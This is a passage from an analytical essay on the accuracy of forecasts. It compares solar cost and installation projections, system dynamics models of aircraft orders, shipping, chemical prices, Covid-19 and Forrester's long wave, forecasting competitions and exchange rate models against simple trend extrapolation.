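Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams had produced them for a comparison of integrated assessment models. The projected declines averaged 2.6 percent a year, and all were below 6 percent. Costs actually fell by 15 percent a year.

The table adds two simple forecasts. One extends the long-run decline of about 10 percent a year. The other applies the module exponent of 0.38 to actual growth in installed capacity, which rose about nineteenfold, from roughly 40 GW to 760 GW.

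| Basis | Yearly decline, percent | Cost in 2020 as a percentage of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the model projections | 2.6 | 77 |
| Limit that no model projection reached | 6 | 54 |
| Long-run trend | 10 | 35 |
| Experience curve with actual installations | 10.6 | 33 |
| Outcome | 15 | 20 |

Both simple forecasts were also too high, but much closer. Measured in logarithms, the average model projection has a skill score of about −4.7 against the long-run trend. The experience curve has an unfair advantage because it uses the solar capacity people actually installed, which nobody knew in 2010, and the estimate of its exponent probably uses some data from after 2010. But Way and colleagues point to a forecast for 2020, published in 2010 and based on Wright's law, that was far more accurate than any of the projections from integrated assessment models or the International Energy Agency.

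The experience curve also helps to diagnose the error. With an exponent of 0.38, a cost decline of 2.6 percent a year corresponds to cumulative capacity growing by 7 percent a year, or doubling in a decade. Actual capacity doubled more than four times. The models must have assumed far too little growth in solar, or learning rates and cost floors that cancelled most of the benefit of growth, or both.

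Optimization alone cannot explain the error. Way and colleagues plotted four cost paths from integrated assessment models, chosen from among the most optimistic, and all four were too high. Three came from optimization models, and the fourth came from IMAGE, whose energy component, TIMER, is a system dynamics model. The IMAGE path covers only China in a baseline scenario, so it is weak evidence about system dynamics in general, but it gives no sign that the method avoided overestimating costs.

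Like the EIA, the modellers reply that their figures are projections under given policies, not forecasts. This is a fair defence of scenarios that assumed little support for solar, because governments then subsidized it heavily. It is a weaker defence of scenarios with the most aggressive climate policies. Solar costs in those scenarios should have fallen faster than they did in the real world, where climate policy was weaker. The projected costs were still too high, so the models' account of solar was wrong.

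Adding learning improved the models, because a model with a fixed cost path cannot represent how more production makes solar cheaper. The table suggests that an experience curve without a cost floor would have removed more than half of the average log error if the modeller had also forecast installations correctly. But newer models may still overestimate costs. Way and colleagues found the same bias in the solar costs collected for the 2022 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and *Clean technology cost projections*, a 2025 data paper, says that many projections for solar and batteries are still too pessimistic.

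Comparing models with one another cannot detect this kind of shared bias. Climate Interactive's *En-ROADS Technical Reference* says that En-ROADS's results are, on average, as close to those of three larger models as those models' results are to one another. The model's developers acknowledge that the comparison is not fully independent, because they check En-ROADS for plausibility against other models' projections. Agreement among these models, like agreement among the five American energy models of 1979, would be more reassuring if the models had first matched what actually happened.

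### How errors grow with time

A forecaster who extends a cost trend should also say how wrong the forecast may be. Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for the likely error by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year, log cost changes by a fixed amount μ plus a random shock with standard deviation σ. Shocks accumulate, so if a silicon shortage makes solar modules unusually expensive this year, the forecast for every later year starts from the higher price.

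The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last m yearly changes and extends it for h years. The resulting error has two parts:

error = h · (true μ − estimated μ) + the sum of h future shocks

If the shocks are independent, the average of m of them has variance σ²/m. Multiplying that average by h multiplies its variance by h², so the first part has variance h²σ²/m. The variances of h future shocks simply add up to hσ². Past and future shocks are independent too, so the total is

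expected squared error = σ² · (h + h²/m)

The two terms are equal when h equals m. When the forecast horizon is longer than the record, misjudging the trend is therefore likely to cause more error than random changes in future years. For solar modules, σ is about 0.15. The table gives the typical error as a factor by which the forecast may be too high or too low.

| Years ahead | With 5 past yearly changes | With 33 past yearly changes |
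|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

A short record adds little error to a forecast of next year's cost but nearly doubles the error factor for a forecast twenty years ahead. In practice, the forecaster also has to estimate σ. With only five yearly changes to estimate it from, the expected ratio of squared error to estimated σ² is twice what it would be if σ were known.

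### Hindcasts across dozens of technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy equipment and household goods. For each technology, they started from every possible year and used only the previous five yearly changes to forecast up to twenty years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts in total. Squared errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicted, but were about twice the predicted size.

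They explained the difference by allowing part of one year's shock to carry over into the next. With a carry-over parameter of 0.63, the predicted errors match the actual ones at nearly every horizon. However, they chose that value to produce the match, and the average of direct estimates from the individual technologies was only 0.25. The test is therefore stronger evidence for how errors grow with the horizon than for their absolute size. Beyond eleven years, there was also some evidence that progress was slightly slower than forecast.

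Enough time has passed for an early check of their solar forecast from 2013. Their method gives a middle estimate for 2024 of 27 cents a watt, with a 95 percent range from about 6 cents to $1.28, all in 2013 dollars. Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for roughly 10 cents in 2024, or between 7 and 8 cents in 2013 dollars, which is inside the range but near the bottom. The range is so wide that it includes prices above those of 2013, which limits its value to anyone planning a power station.

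Farmer and Lafond tested only one rule, but Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, using data for 62 technologies. Wright's law did best in their hindcasts. The constant-rate rule was close behind, though it fell slightly further back at long horizons. A rule based on annual instead of cumulative production did worse at short horizons. A formula by Nordhaus that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. The choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice among the remaining rules.

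They also applied the constant-rate rule to data up to 2009 and forecast that electricity from household solar systems would cost 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. They estimated that large solar plants cost about two-thirds as much, so the equivalent forecast is 4 cents, with a range of 2 to 8. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the actual world average for large plants in 2020 at 5.7 cents. Unlike most others, this forecast was too low, but the actual cost was well within its range.

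Lafond and colleagues tested the experience curve more generously, running hindcasts on 51 technologies with the actual future production, which a real forecaster would not have. The curve still did only slightly better than the time trend, because cumulative production usually grows smoothly and knowing it therefore adds little to knowing the date. Alberth had earlier found the experience curve vastly superior, but measured horizons in doublings of production instead of years. For forecasting cost in a given year with no change of policy, the time trend seems just as good and needs less information. The experience curve is more useful for estimating what a subsidy would achieve, provided that production itself lowers costs.

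Way and colleagues repeated this kind of hindcast, again using actual deployment, for solar, wind, batteries and electrolyzers (machines that make hydrogen from water). For the first three, most later costs fell within the 95 percent ranges. The forecasts for electrolyzers were less accurate because the record is short and volatile.

### Experts and trends

People who know a technology well might anticipate changes that a trend line misses. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested this on six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They compared experts' forecasts of 2019 costs with those from four methods that predict cost from either time or installed capacity. They call these methods "model-based", but all four are versions of the two simple rules, not structural models of the energy system.

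The rules' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges, which were too narrow. The rules' middle estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by CMCC, the Italian climate research centre that took part. But both the experts and the rules were too pessimistic about costs for five of the six technologies.

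Six related technologies over at most ten years make a small sample. All six were in the energy sector, which governments were pushing in the same direction, so one unexpected wave of policy could have caused most of the errors. Meng and colleagues therefore decline to conclude that the rules beat experts in general.

### Forecasting how much solar people install

The best-known projections of solar installations come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which is separate from the American EIA. For many years the IEA used a large simulation model to produce its annual *World Energy Outlook*. A study of every edition from 1993 to 2022, reported by the trade publication pv magazine, found that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate but those of solar power were far too low.

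Researcher Auke Hoekstra drew a well-known graph of the solar projections. Koomey explains in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that successive editions projected that yearly installations would stay near their current level. Each new edition started from the latest, higher figure and again projected little change. An elaborate model thus produced nearly the same result as a naive forecast of no change.

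The obvious alternative is to assume constant growth. Way and colleagues report that solar generation grew by an average of 44 percent a year over the thirty years to 2020. The next table applies that rate to yearly installations and compares the result with a forecast of no change. pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026) gives the IEA's figure for actual installations, 605 GW.

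| Starting year | Installations that year, GW | No-change forecast for 2025 | Forecast for 2025 with 44 percent growth | Outcome in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | about 17 | 17 | 4,000 | 605 |
| 2020 | about 140 | 140 | 870 | 605 |

Starting from 2020, the constant-growth forecast is 43 percent too high, which is better than the no-change forecast, at 77 percent too low. Starting from 2010, neither is useful. The no-change forecast is too low by a factor of 36 and the constant-growth forecast is too high by a factor of nearly 7, though the constant-growth forecast has a much larger error in gigawatts. Solar costs were therefore far easier to extrapolate than solar installations. An experience curve carries errors in forecast installations into the cost forecast, but makes them smaller. With the exponent b at 0.38, overestimating cumulative production sevenfold makes the cost forecast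 too low by a factor of about two.

The research firm BloombergNEF also underestimated solar growth. In 2019 it forecast that the world would install 124 to 157 GW of solar in 2021, and it later raised this range to 160 to 209 GW, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. Market analysts without a large energy model made a similar mistake to the IEA's, so caution about rapid growth probably explains part of the IEA's low forecasts.

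The IEA again forecasts flat annual solar installations in its latest renewables report. It expects 3,600 GW of new solar between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, 2026). That is 600 GW a year, almost exactly the amount installed in 2025. The IEA calls this a forecast, so it can't be defended as only a policy scenario.

The flat forecast may be right this time. Installations grew by only 12 percent in 2025, and China accounted for 61 percent of them, so the world total depends heavily on one country's policy. The IEA had already cut its forecast for renewable power by 5 percent in October 2025 because it expected less solar, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* reports that total additions of renewable capacity are falling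 in 2026. Extrapolating 44 percent growth would give about 870 GW of new solar in 2026, which now looks very unlikely.

Forecasters usually predict such a slowdown by fitting an S-shaped curve to past installations. But as with the small growth model and Hubbert's oil curves, early data provide little information about the ceiling. In an Oxford thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) identifies biases in the standard ways of fitting these curves and uses the history of other technologies to supply some of the missing information.

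### Technologies that did not get cheaper

Nuclear power is the main counterexample to the usual experience curve, in which costs fall as experience accumulates. In the 1970s it grew about as fast as solar and batteries have in recent decades, but its costs rose. In Farmer and Lafond's data on American plants, the cost of nuclear electricity rose by an average of about 14 percent a year (0.13 in logarithms). For several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Extending the recorded trend would at least have correctly predicted that costs would rise, unlike a model that assumed all new technologies get cheaper with experience.

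For their successful hindcasts, Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and petrol. They made this selection using the whole record, including the years that the hindcasts treated as the future, so a forecaster early in a technology's history would not have known whether it would be removed. The hindcasts therefore show how well trends continue in technologies that did improve, and probably make extrapolation look somewhat better than it would have been in practice. Nagy and colleagues were less selective, but they too could include only technologies with at least ten years of published figures.

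Most technologies do not improve as solar has. Way and colleagues say that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority have stayed roughly constant, and that the cost of capturing and storing carbon dioxide has not fallen in fifty years of commercial use. It takes several years of data before a trend line can distinguish technologies that are getting cheaper from those that are not.

Knowledge of how a technology works may help before then. Way and colleagues note some evidence that modular technologies, which factories make in many identical units, improve faster, though modularity explains only a small part of the variation. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex and customized a technology's components were, instead of asking for its future cost. They then converted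 the ratings into likely learning rates. When they checked the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, its cost ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. All three had become cheaper, so the check doesn't show whether the method would have predicted that nuclear power's costs would rise.

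## Aircraft orders, chemical prices and epidemics: forecasting a reversal

Solar costs fell steadily for decades, so a trend line suits them. Airliner orders rise for several years and then collapse, partly because of the rise itself, so feedback models should have their best chance with series like this.

### A boom in aircraft orders

Between 1987 and 1994, the consultancy Pugh-Roberts Associates built a system dynamics model of the world market for commercial jets, first for an aircraft manufacturer and later for a parts supplier. The manufacturer wanted to know whether orders were near another peak and whether to add capacity. Lyneis describes how a boom builds and ends:

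1. The economy grows and people fly more. Airlines can spread their fixed costs over more passengers, so they cut fares, which attracts still more passengers.
2. Airlines project this growth forward and order enough aircraft to meet it.
3. Manufacturers add capacity slowly, so an aircraft that used to take two years to arrive now takes three. Airlines respond by ordering further ahead, which lengthens the queue again. Some place orders with two manufacturers, intending to cancel or delay one.
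4. The new aircraft arrive and raise the airlines' fixed costs. Fares go up and demand grows more slowly.
5. Aircraft ordered during the boom keep arriving. Airlines now have too many seats and stop ordering.

The third step can produce a boom by itself. Suppose airlines need 500 new aircraft a year. With a two-year wait they need 1,000 on order, and with a three-year wait they need 1,500. If the wait grows from two years to three during a single year, they order 1,000 aircraft that year instead of 500, even though air travel hasn't increased. If the wait falls back to two years during a later year, they can go that year without ordering any.

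The first run of the model indicated that the peak had almost arrived, but the manufacturer's orders were still rising. Its sales staff explained that leasing companies, which used to finance aircraft ordered by airlines, had begun to order fleets of their own. The consultants added leasing companies to the model, using the manufacturer's estimates of how much market share these companies wanted and how far airlines would count leased aircraft in their own plans. The revised model forecast a peak around 1989 and then a steep downturn, and both happened. The manufacturer had meanwhile dropped its plans for extra capacity.

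The consultants revised the model before the peak, so the revision did not rely on hindsight. But the first version was about two years early, and the correction came from people in the industry. In Lyneis's tests, the model gets the timing and size of both the peak and the trough wrong if it omits the leasing companies or keeps delivery times at their 1987 level. Different assumptions about economic growth or oil prices change the forecast very little, which supports the view that the industry creates much of its own cycle. The peak also came before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, although the war and the recession probably deepened the slump.

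Lyneis gives no naive baseline for the aircraft forecast. Extrapolating constant growth from 1987 would have missed the peak, but a forecaster could also have extrapolated the cycle. Orders had last peaked in the late 1970s, and adding Größler's cycle length of eight to ten years gives a date between about 1986 and 1989. This method would also have warned the manufacturer, though less precisely than the model. The model also gave a reason to expect airlines to cancel many of the orders. When the client tried high and low estimates for the leasing companies, the number of orders changed, but the model still showed heavy over-ordering in 1989 and 1990, which was enough for a decision about factory capacity.

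All this evidence comes from the firm that sold the model. Lyneis shows the forecast as a graph, without giving a figure for its error. The graph marks separate dates for the first prediction and the last calibration, so the curve may differ from the one the client first saw.

### Helicopters: a fit to known sales

Lyneis also compares two models of helicopter sales in North America to show that system dynamics forecasts better than statistics. One is a regression that estimates sales from the previous year's economic growth and change in oil prices. It has an R² of 0.4, meaning it accounts for 40 percent of the variation in sales. The other, a simulation with feedback loops like those in the aircraft model, has an R² of 0.84.

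This comparison measures how well the model fits sales figures for 1976 to 1986, which the modellers already had. With only eleven yearly figures, even a regression on eight series of random numbers would reach an R² of 0.8 on average. The simulation's equations make it less flexible than such a regression, but Lyneis does not say how many parameters the team adjusted.

The regression was also a weak benchmark. It did not use earlier sales, although statisticians routinely use the last two or three values of a series to forecast a cycle. A fair test would have been a hindcast, with both kinds of model fitted to data up to, say, 1982.

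### Thirty years of shipping forecasts

*Forecasting Turning Points in Shipping Freight Rates* (Randers and Goluke, 2007) describes a longer record. Jorgen Randers, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, and Ulrich Goluke built system dynamics models of the oil tanker market and sold forecasts to shipowners from the early 1980s.

Their simplest model has two balancing loops. In the first, when freight rates rise, owners run their ships faster, load them more fully and postpone maintenance. This can increase the work a ship does in a year by 50 percent, and the extra supply pushes rates down again, producing a cycle of about four years. In the second, owners respond to higher rates by ordering new ships, which arrive much later and produce a cycle of about twenty years.

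Randers and Goluke say they can usually forecast the timing of the next one or two turning points, one to four years ahead, to within about six months, but not how far rates will move. In 1988 they expected a sudden fall in ship values in 1990. One client sold all his ships in 1989, making about $5 million, and the market collapsed the following spring. They also forecast the tanker upturn of 2003 years in advance. Their failures include forecasting a mid-1980s upturn that hardly happened and missing a severe slump in dry cargo in the late 1990s.

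In the late 1970s, an earlier and larger model of theirs showed no real recovery in rates until 1990. They didn't believe this result and spent several years trying to remove it, but the slump lasted well into the 1990s, apart from a brief recovery around 1990. However, they attribute the slump's unusual length to a shock from outside the industry, a 50 percent fall in demand for oil transport between 1978 and 1986.

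The record is hard to judge without a full table of hits and misses. If peaks come every four years, a random date has a one in four chance of falling within six months of one by luck. Adding four years to the date of the last peak would do better, although the cycle's length varies by at least 20 percent, or about ten months. The claimed accuracy of six months is a modest improvement on that rule.

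The model also depends partly on extrapolation. With realistic parameters its oscillations die out, so Randers and Goluke feed in a forecast of transport demand that continues past trends and cycles. Some of the regularity in the model's forecast therefore comes from this input. They acknowledge that they can't completely rule out an external cause for the four-year cycle.

Randers and Goluke, writing in 2007, also count the forecast of a peak in 2006 as a success, but by May 2008 the main index of dry-cargo rates had more than doubled from its 2006 level. The forecast was for tankers, but they treat world shipping as one market whose rates rise and fall together.

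### A chemical price model without feedback

*Pushing the Limits*, a paper presented in 2013, describes an attempt to forecast the price of a petrochemical one month ahead. The client, a large buyer of the chemical, had already hired at least six other consultants, and its own experts had beaten all of them.

The system dynamics consultants began with a feedback model in which the chemical's price depended on the cost of its raw material and on how tight the market was. The model reproduced most of nine years of prices, but not a lasting drop after one unusual global event. To forecast the chemical's price, they first needed to forecast the raw material's, which would have required a model of the world oil market. Commercial forecasts of the raw material's price were basically flat. The feedback model's forecasts were too inaccurate, and the client threatened to stop paying.

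The consultants then guessed that the experts did well because their forecasts were partly self-fulfilling. If most buyers expect a higher price, they buy early and push the price up. The final model therefore estimated traders' expectations from recent price trends, planned plant shutdowns and a few other factors, and it contained no significant feedback loops.

In a test on 24 past months, the model's price was within the client's tolerance in 21 months and its direction was right in 22. But the consultants had used the same 24 months to calibrate the model and to choose its seven factors from about fifteen candidates. They then ran it live for six months. In one month they loaded the wrong data, and later the model missed a change in the world economy. The client was pleased and kept using the model, but the paper gives no accuracy figures for the six live months.

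The consultants report that the experts and the model together forecast better than either did alone. They don't compare the model with a forecast of no change, or with the assumption that the price will keep moving in the same direction as last month. The second comparison would matter more, because the model was close to a trend extrapolation. Its first version, worked out on paper, extended the raw material's recent price trend by one month and adjusted it slightly for news. The project is better evidence for the value of studying a market carefully than for the value of feedback models.

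### Covid-19: half a million recorded forecasts

Epidemics aren't a technology, but unlike in the commercial cases, many teams recorded their forecasts in advance. From April 2020, research groups sent predictions of Covid-19 deaths to a public collection run with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022) analysed 490,210 of these forecasts from 61 models. The forecasts covered weekly deaths in 57 places, mostly US states, one to twenty weeks ahead. The baseline was a forecast of no change in weekly deaths.

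Many teams used compartmental models, the usual structural models in epidemiology. The standard version has four stocks: people who are susceptible, exposed, infectious and removed (recovered or dead). Other teams fitted curves or used machine learning without representing how infection spreads.

Curve-fitting and machine-learning models did better on average than ordinary compartmental models in forecasts up to four or five weeks ahead, but worse in longer ones. Compartmental models did best at both short and long horizons if their builders reset the stocks to match the latest data before each forecast. The advantage of structural models may also have grown faster with the horizon after deaths had changed direction, as one would expect if structure helps most with reversals.

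The no-change forecast still beat many of the models. Rahmandad and colleagues explain this with a balancing loop. When deaths rise, people become more careful and governments impose restrictions, so infections fall, and then deaths do too. People then relax, and infections rise again. The epidemic therefore tends to return to the point where each infected person infects one other person and deaths stay roughly constant.

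To test the importance of this loop, they built a simple system dynamics model called SEIRb, in which the transmission rate β depends on recent deaths:

β = β₀ · w / (1 + α · f)^γ

β₀ is the transmission rate when nobody is worried, w is the effect of the weather, and f is the recent death rate as people perceive it, with a delay. The constants α and γ set how strongly people respond. For example, suppose each infected person would infect 2.5 others if nobody took precautions, γ is 1, the weather has no effect, and α is 0.15 when f is in daily deaths per million people.

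| Perceived daily deaths per million | People infected by each case |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.6 |

The epidemic grows when deaths are below 10 per million and shrinks when they are above it. People respond late, so deaths overshoot this level in both directions, which produces waves.

Rahmandad and colleagues calibrated SEIRb to the data available on each of 46 dates and forecast the next twenty weeks. SEIRb was more accurate than the median of all the models' forecasts, which is hard to beat, and ranked second for horizons beyond five weeks. Without the response to deaths, it was clearly less accurate than the median and most individual models. Resetting the stocks improved the forecasts only for about the first eight weeks.

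SEIRb's results are a hindcast, because its builders designed it after seeing the waves it had to forecast, and they acknowledge that hindsight probably helped. Models whose forecasts were recorded in advance provide better evidence. One of them, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), assumed that restrictions would begin when projected deaths passed 8 per million a day. It was one of the two best models at long horizons. The other, YYG-ParamSearch, did as well by extrapolating future transmission rates, so modeling the response to deaths was not the only way to forecast well.

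The sample is also effectively smaller than half a million forecasts, because the country had only about three waves in that year and they overlapped between states. Rahmandad and colleagues point out that a model that happened to get the peak of the autumn 2020 wave right could score well everywhere. The forecasts end before the Delta variant and mass vaccination affected deaths, and few teams forecast more than twelve weeks ahead.

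### Forrester's long wave

The most ambitious attempt to forecast a reversal with system dynamics was Jay Forrester's National Model of the American economy. Forrester says in *The System Dynamics National Model* that it took about 15 years and contained more than 1,500 equations. It ran without outside data on the economy's path. It produced both ordinary business cycles and a rise and fall in economic activity lasting about 50 years, known as the long wave or Kondratieff cycle.

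The main mechanism resembles the one in aircraft orders. When firms want more machines, the makers of machines need more machines too, which increases demand further. The economy builds far more factories and offices than it needs, and then spends a decade or more building too few. Forrester thought this explained the depressions of the 1830s, 1890s and 1930s.

Forrester made predictions with this model, although Peterson and Müller (2026), in *A Technique for Estimating the Progress of System Dynamics*, recall that he originally said good models should not be used for prediction. Donella Meadows (1987), who had worked with him, wrote three days after the stock market crash of October 1987 that he had been predicting a depression. She credited him with "astounding accuracy" on rising real interest rates, falling inflation and bank failures. After retiring in 1989, Forrester gave dates in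 The Systems Thinker's *The Economy*. John Sterman, who worked on the same model, gave different dates during the recession of 1990–91, according to The Systems Thinker's *Not All Recessions Are Created Equal*.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| High real interest rates and falling inflation in the 1980s | Both happened |
| A depression after the boom of the 1980s (Forrester) | A recession of eight months, then ten years of growth |
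| Worsening recessions, for at least one and probably two more (Forrester) | The recessions of 1990–91 and 2001 were both milder than that of 1981–82 |
| Lowest point in the mid-1990s (Forrester) | The economy was growing steadily |
| A recession in 1990–91 "deeper and longer-lasting than most people think" (Sterman) | Short and fairly mild, though unemployment kept rising until 1992 |
| Lowest point probably in that recession, then a new expansion using computers and biotechnology (Sterman) | A long expansion followed, with computers at its centre |

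Sterman's forecast was better than Forrester's. He put the peak at about 1979, expected no repeat of the Great Depression and warned against assuming the decline would last forever. But two experts using the same model disagreed by several years about where the economy was in its cycle, so the model did not determine the date.

Assuming constant growth would have predicted total output far better than Forrester did. The American economy grew by about 3.2 percent a year after inflation in the 1970s, and extending that rate from 1980 gives a forecast for 2000 that is only about 4 percent too low. Forrester correctly predicted changes in interest rates and inflation that the trend line would have missed, but he was wrong in his central forecast that growth would give way to a long decline.

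The 2008 crisis followed a building boom and heavy borrowing, as in Forrester's theory, so it could be seen as a late arrival of the depression he forecast. But it came more than ten years after his date for the lowest point, and a theory that allows such a delay is hard to test. Another possibility is that government action prevented the depression. Forrester had tested one such policy in his model by making credit easier for 15 years, and it made the eventual slump deeper.

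### Delays, earlier cycles and horizons

In the more successful cases, the forecasters could observe the important delays. Aircraft makers know how long a customer waits for delivery, and doctors soon learned how long Covid-19 takes to kill. Shipping is a partial exception, because Randers and Goluke had to assume a four-year delay between freight rates and new orders to match the data, which was longer than people in the industry believed. Most of the delays in the National Model were impossible to measure directly. Only about 30 of its more than 200 stocks were physical quantities such as inventories. The others represented money, information and people's perceptions.

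The successful forecasters also had data on earlier cycles.

| Case | Length of a cycle | Forecast horizon | Earlier cycles available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft orders | 8–10 years | About 2 years to the peak | One or two since 1970 |
| Tanker rates | About 4 years | 1–4 years | About six by 1975 |
| Covid-19 deaths | A few months | 1–20 weeks | None at first, later one or two in many states |
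| Long wave | 45–60 years | From a few years to over a decade | Three depressions |

The number of cycles can't be the whole explanation, since Forrester had three depressions to study and the aircraft modellers had at most two full cycles. The aircraft cycles, though, were recent and well recorded, and the rules had changed only partly. The long wave's earlier depressions occurred in a very different economy. Sterman noted that the government controlled about a tenth of national output in the 1920s and a third by 1991. *An Integrated Theory of the Economic Long Wave* mentions competing explanations based on innovation, labour, scarce resources and class struggle, and three depressions are too few to choose among them.

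The successful forecasts looked at most a few years ahead. Forrester's rule of thumb, that one can forecast an oscillation about a quarter of a cycle ahead, is too generous for the long wave. A quarter of that 50-year cycle is more than twelve years, so his forecast of a low point in the mid-1990s was well within the limit and still failed. In twelve years, governments and companies can change the relationships that a modeller has estimated. The aircraft modellers found such a change within months and had time to correct their forecast before the peak. World3's predicted decline is harder to check this way, because its builders were forecasting decades ahead and had no earlier worldwide collapse to learn from.

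## Why added structure often costs accuracy

Most of the cases so far rest on a handful of outcomes. Researchers have compared far more forecasts of sales, exchange rates and other business series, because the outcomes are known within months. Simple methods have usually done well in these comparisons, for reasons that also apply to technology.

### Simple and complex methods compared

*Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) reviewed 32 papers containing 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods. The simple method was more accurate or about equally accurate in 84 percent of the comparisons. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were 27 percent larger on average.

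Green and Armstrong call a method simple, however many variables it has, if the people who use its forecasts can understand how it works, how it represents existing knowledge, how its parts fit together and how the forecast bears on their decision. Of the 97 comparisons in their review, 62 compared one extrapolation method with another, so the review is mainly evidence against elaborate statistics. Only 23 involved causal models, but they also support simpler methods. In one study of air passenger traffic, exponential smoothing (an average of past values that gives recent ones more weight) had errors about 11 percent smaller than those of ten econometric models.

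The two reviewers describe their assessments as crude. They themselves decided which methods counted as simple, and one of them, Armstrong, had long argued for simple methods. However, they repeatedly asked colleagues for contrary evidence and published their ratings.

The forecasting competitions run by Spyros Makridakis leave less room for judgement, because the organisers hold back the outcomes and score all entries by the same rule. *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) traces the results back to a 1979 study, in which a no-change forecast adjusted for the seasons was 1.4 percent more accurate than the Box-Jenkins method, then the most popular statistical approach. The competitions of 1982 and 1993 had similar results, and in 2000 a simple method called Theta beat the same no-change forecast by about 2.5 percent.

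Complex methods began to win with the fourth competition, M4, which used 100,000 time series. The winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network and was 9.4 percent more accurate than an average of simple smoothing methods. But all six entries that used only machine learning did worse than that average, and only one beat the naive forecast, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*.

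In the fifth competition, teams forecast Walmart's sales 28 days ahead. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that the winner, a student using machine learning, had an error 22.4 percent lower than that of the best standard method, again exponential smoothing. But only 7.5 percent of the 5,507 teams beat that method, and fewer than half beat a forecast of no change.

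The winners of the M5 forecasting competition succeeded with complex methods partly because they could learn from 42,840 related series at once, whereas someone forecasting world industrial output has only one. The winning methods also learned patterns from data without simulating how shoppers or shops behave, so they were not structural models.

When the M5 organisers added data on promotions and special events to exponential smoothing, the error fell by about 6 percent on average and by 26 percent for Walmart's total sales, although forecasts for individual products did not improve. A retailer knows its promotions and holidays in advance and has seen many of them before, but energy modellers had neither advantage with oil prices.

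### Four sources of error

A structural forecast can fail because the model has the wrong structure, because its parameters are badly estimated, because the inputs from outside the model are wrong, or because of random events. The total error is the sum of these four parts:

y − g(x̂, θ̂) = [f(x) − g(x, θ)] + [g(x, θ) − g(x, θ̂)] + [g(x, θ̂) − g(x̂, θ̂)] + ε

Here y is the outcome, f is the true relationship, and g is the model's version of it. The symbol x stands for the true outside inputs, θ for the best parameter values the model could have, and ε for noise. A hat marks the forecaster's estimate. The three brackets are the errors from structure, parameters and inputs.

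The earlier cases include errors of structure, parameters and inputs. Hubbert and Naill made an error of structure when they treated recoverable oil and gas as fixed by geology. The ceiling of a growth curve is a parameter that is hard to estimate from early data. The rising oil prices fed into the 1979 energy models were wrong inputs. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, adds two more sources of error. The starting point can be mismeasured, which we can count as an input error, and the economy can change during the forecast period, which makes a previously correct structure wrong.

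A trend line leaves out every cause, so its structural error is large, but it has few parameters and no outside inputs. Adding a real cause reduces the structural error but usually increases the errors from parameters and inputs. The forecast improves only if the reduction is larger than the increase. Errors can also cancel, as those in World3's birth and death rates did, so correcting only one of them may make the forecast worse.

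### Exchange rates with the inputs known

In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (1983), Meese and Rogoff removed one of the four errors, the error in forecasting inputs, by giving the three leading structural models they tested the true future values of those inputs. The models explained exchange rates by money supplies, incomes, interest rates, expected inflation and, in one model, trade balances. Starting in November 1976, Meese and Rogoff estimated each model on the data available so far, forecast up to twelve months ahead, then added a month of data and repeated the process.

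The models still did no better than a forecast of no change. In a version that used price levels instead of money supplies, their typical error in forecasting the dollar-mark rate twelve months ahead was 15 to 18 percent, compared with 13 percent for the no-change forecast. These errors give skill scores of about −0.4 to −0.8.

Another possible explanation was bad parameter estimates, since the models had only a few years of data. Meese and Rogoff's *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983) tested this by taking a range of parameter values from theory and earlier research instead of estimating them. The models still forecast less accurately than a random walk at horizons under twelve months, though they sometimes did better than it at longer horizons. This suggests that the structure was wrong, or that the noise was too large for any structure to help.

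Engel, Mark and West favour the second explanation in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*. They argue that beating a forecast of no change is too strict a test, because the standard models imply that exchange rates are hard to forecast. This is a fair defence of the models as explanations, but it gives forecasters no reason to use them.

Later results are better for the models. Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, found that a similar model fitted poorly from the 1970s to the early 1990s and steadily better after that. In later periods it also passed a test against a forecast of no change, using data outside the estimation sample. They tentatively credit central banks' adoption of inflation targets, which left less room for self-fulfilling expectations. However, the model explains each month's change partly by that month's interest rates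 and financial stress, which a forecaster would not yet know. The test also allows for errors in the estimated parameters, so a model can pass it without forecasting more accurately than no change.

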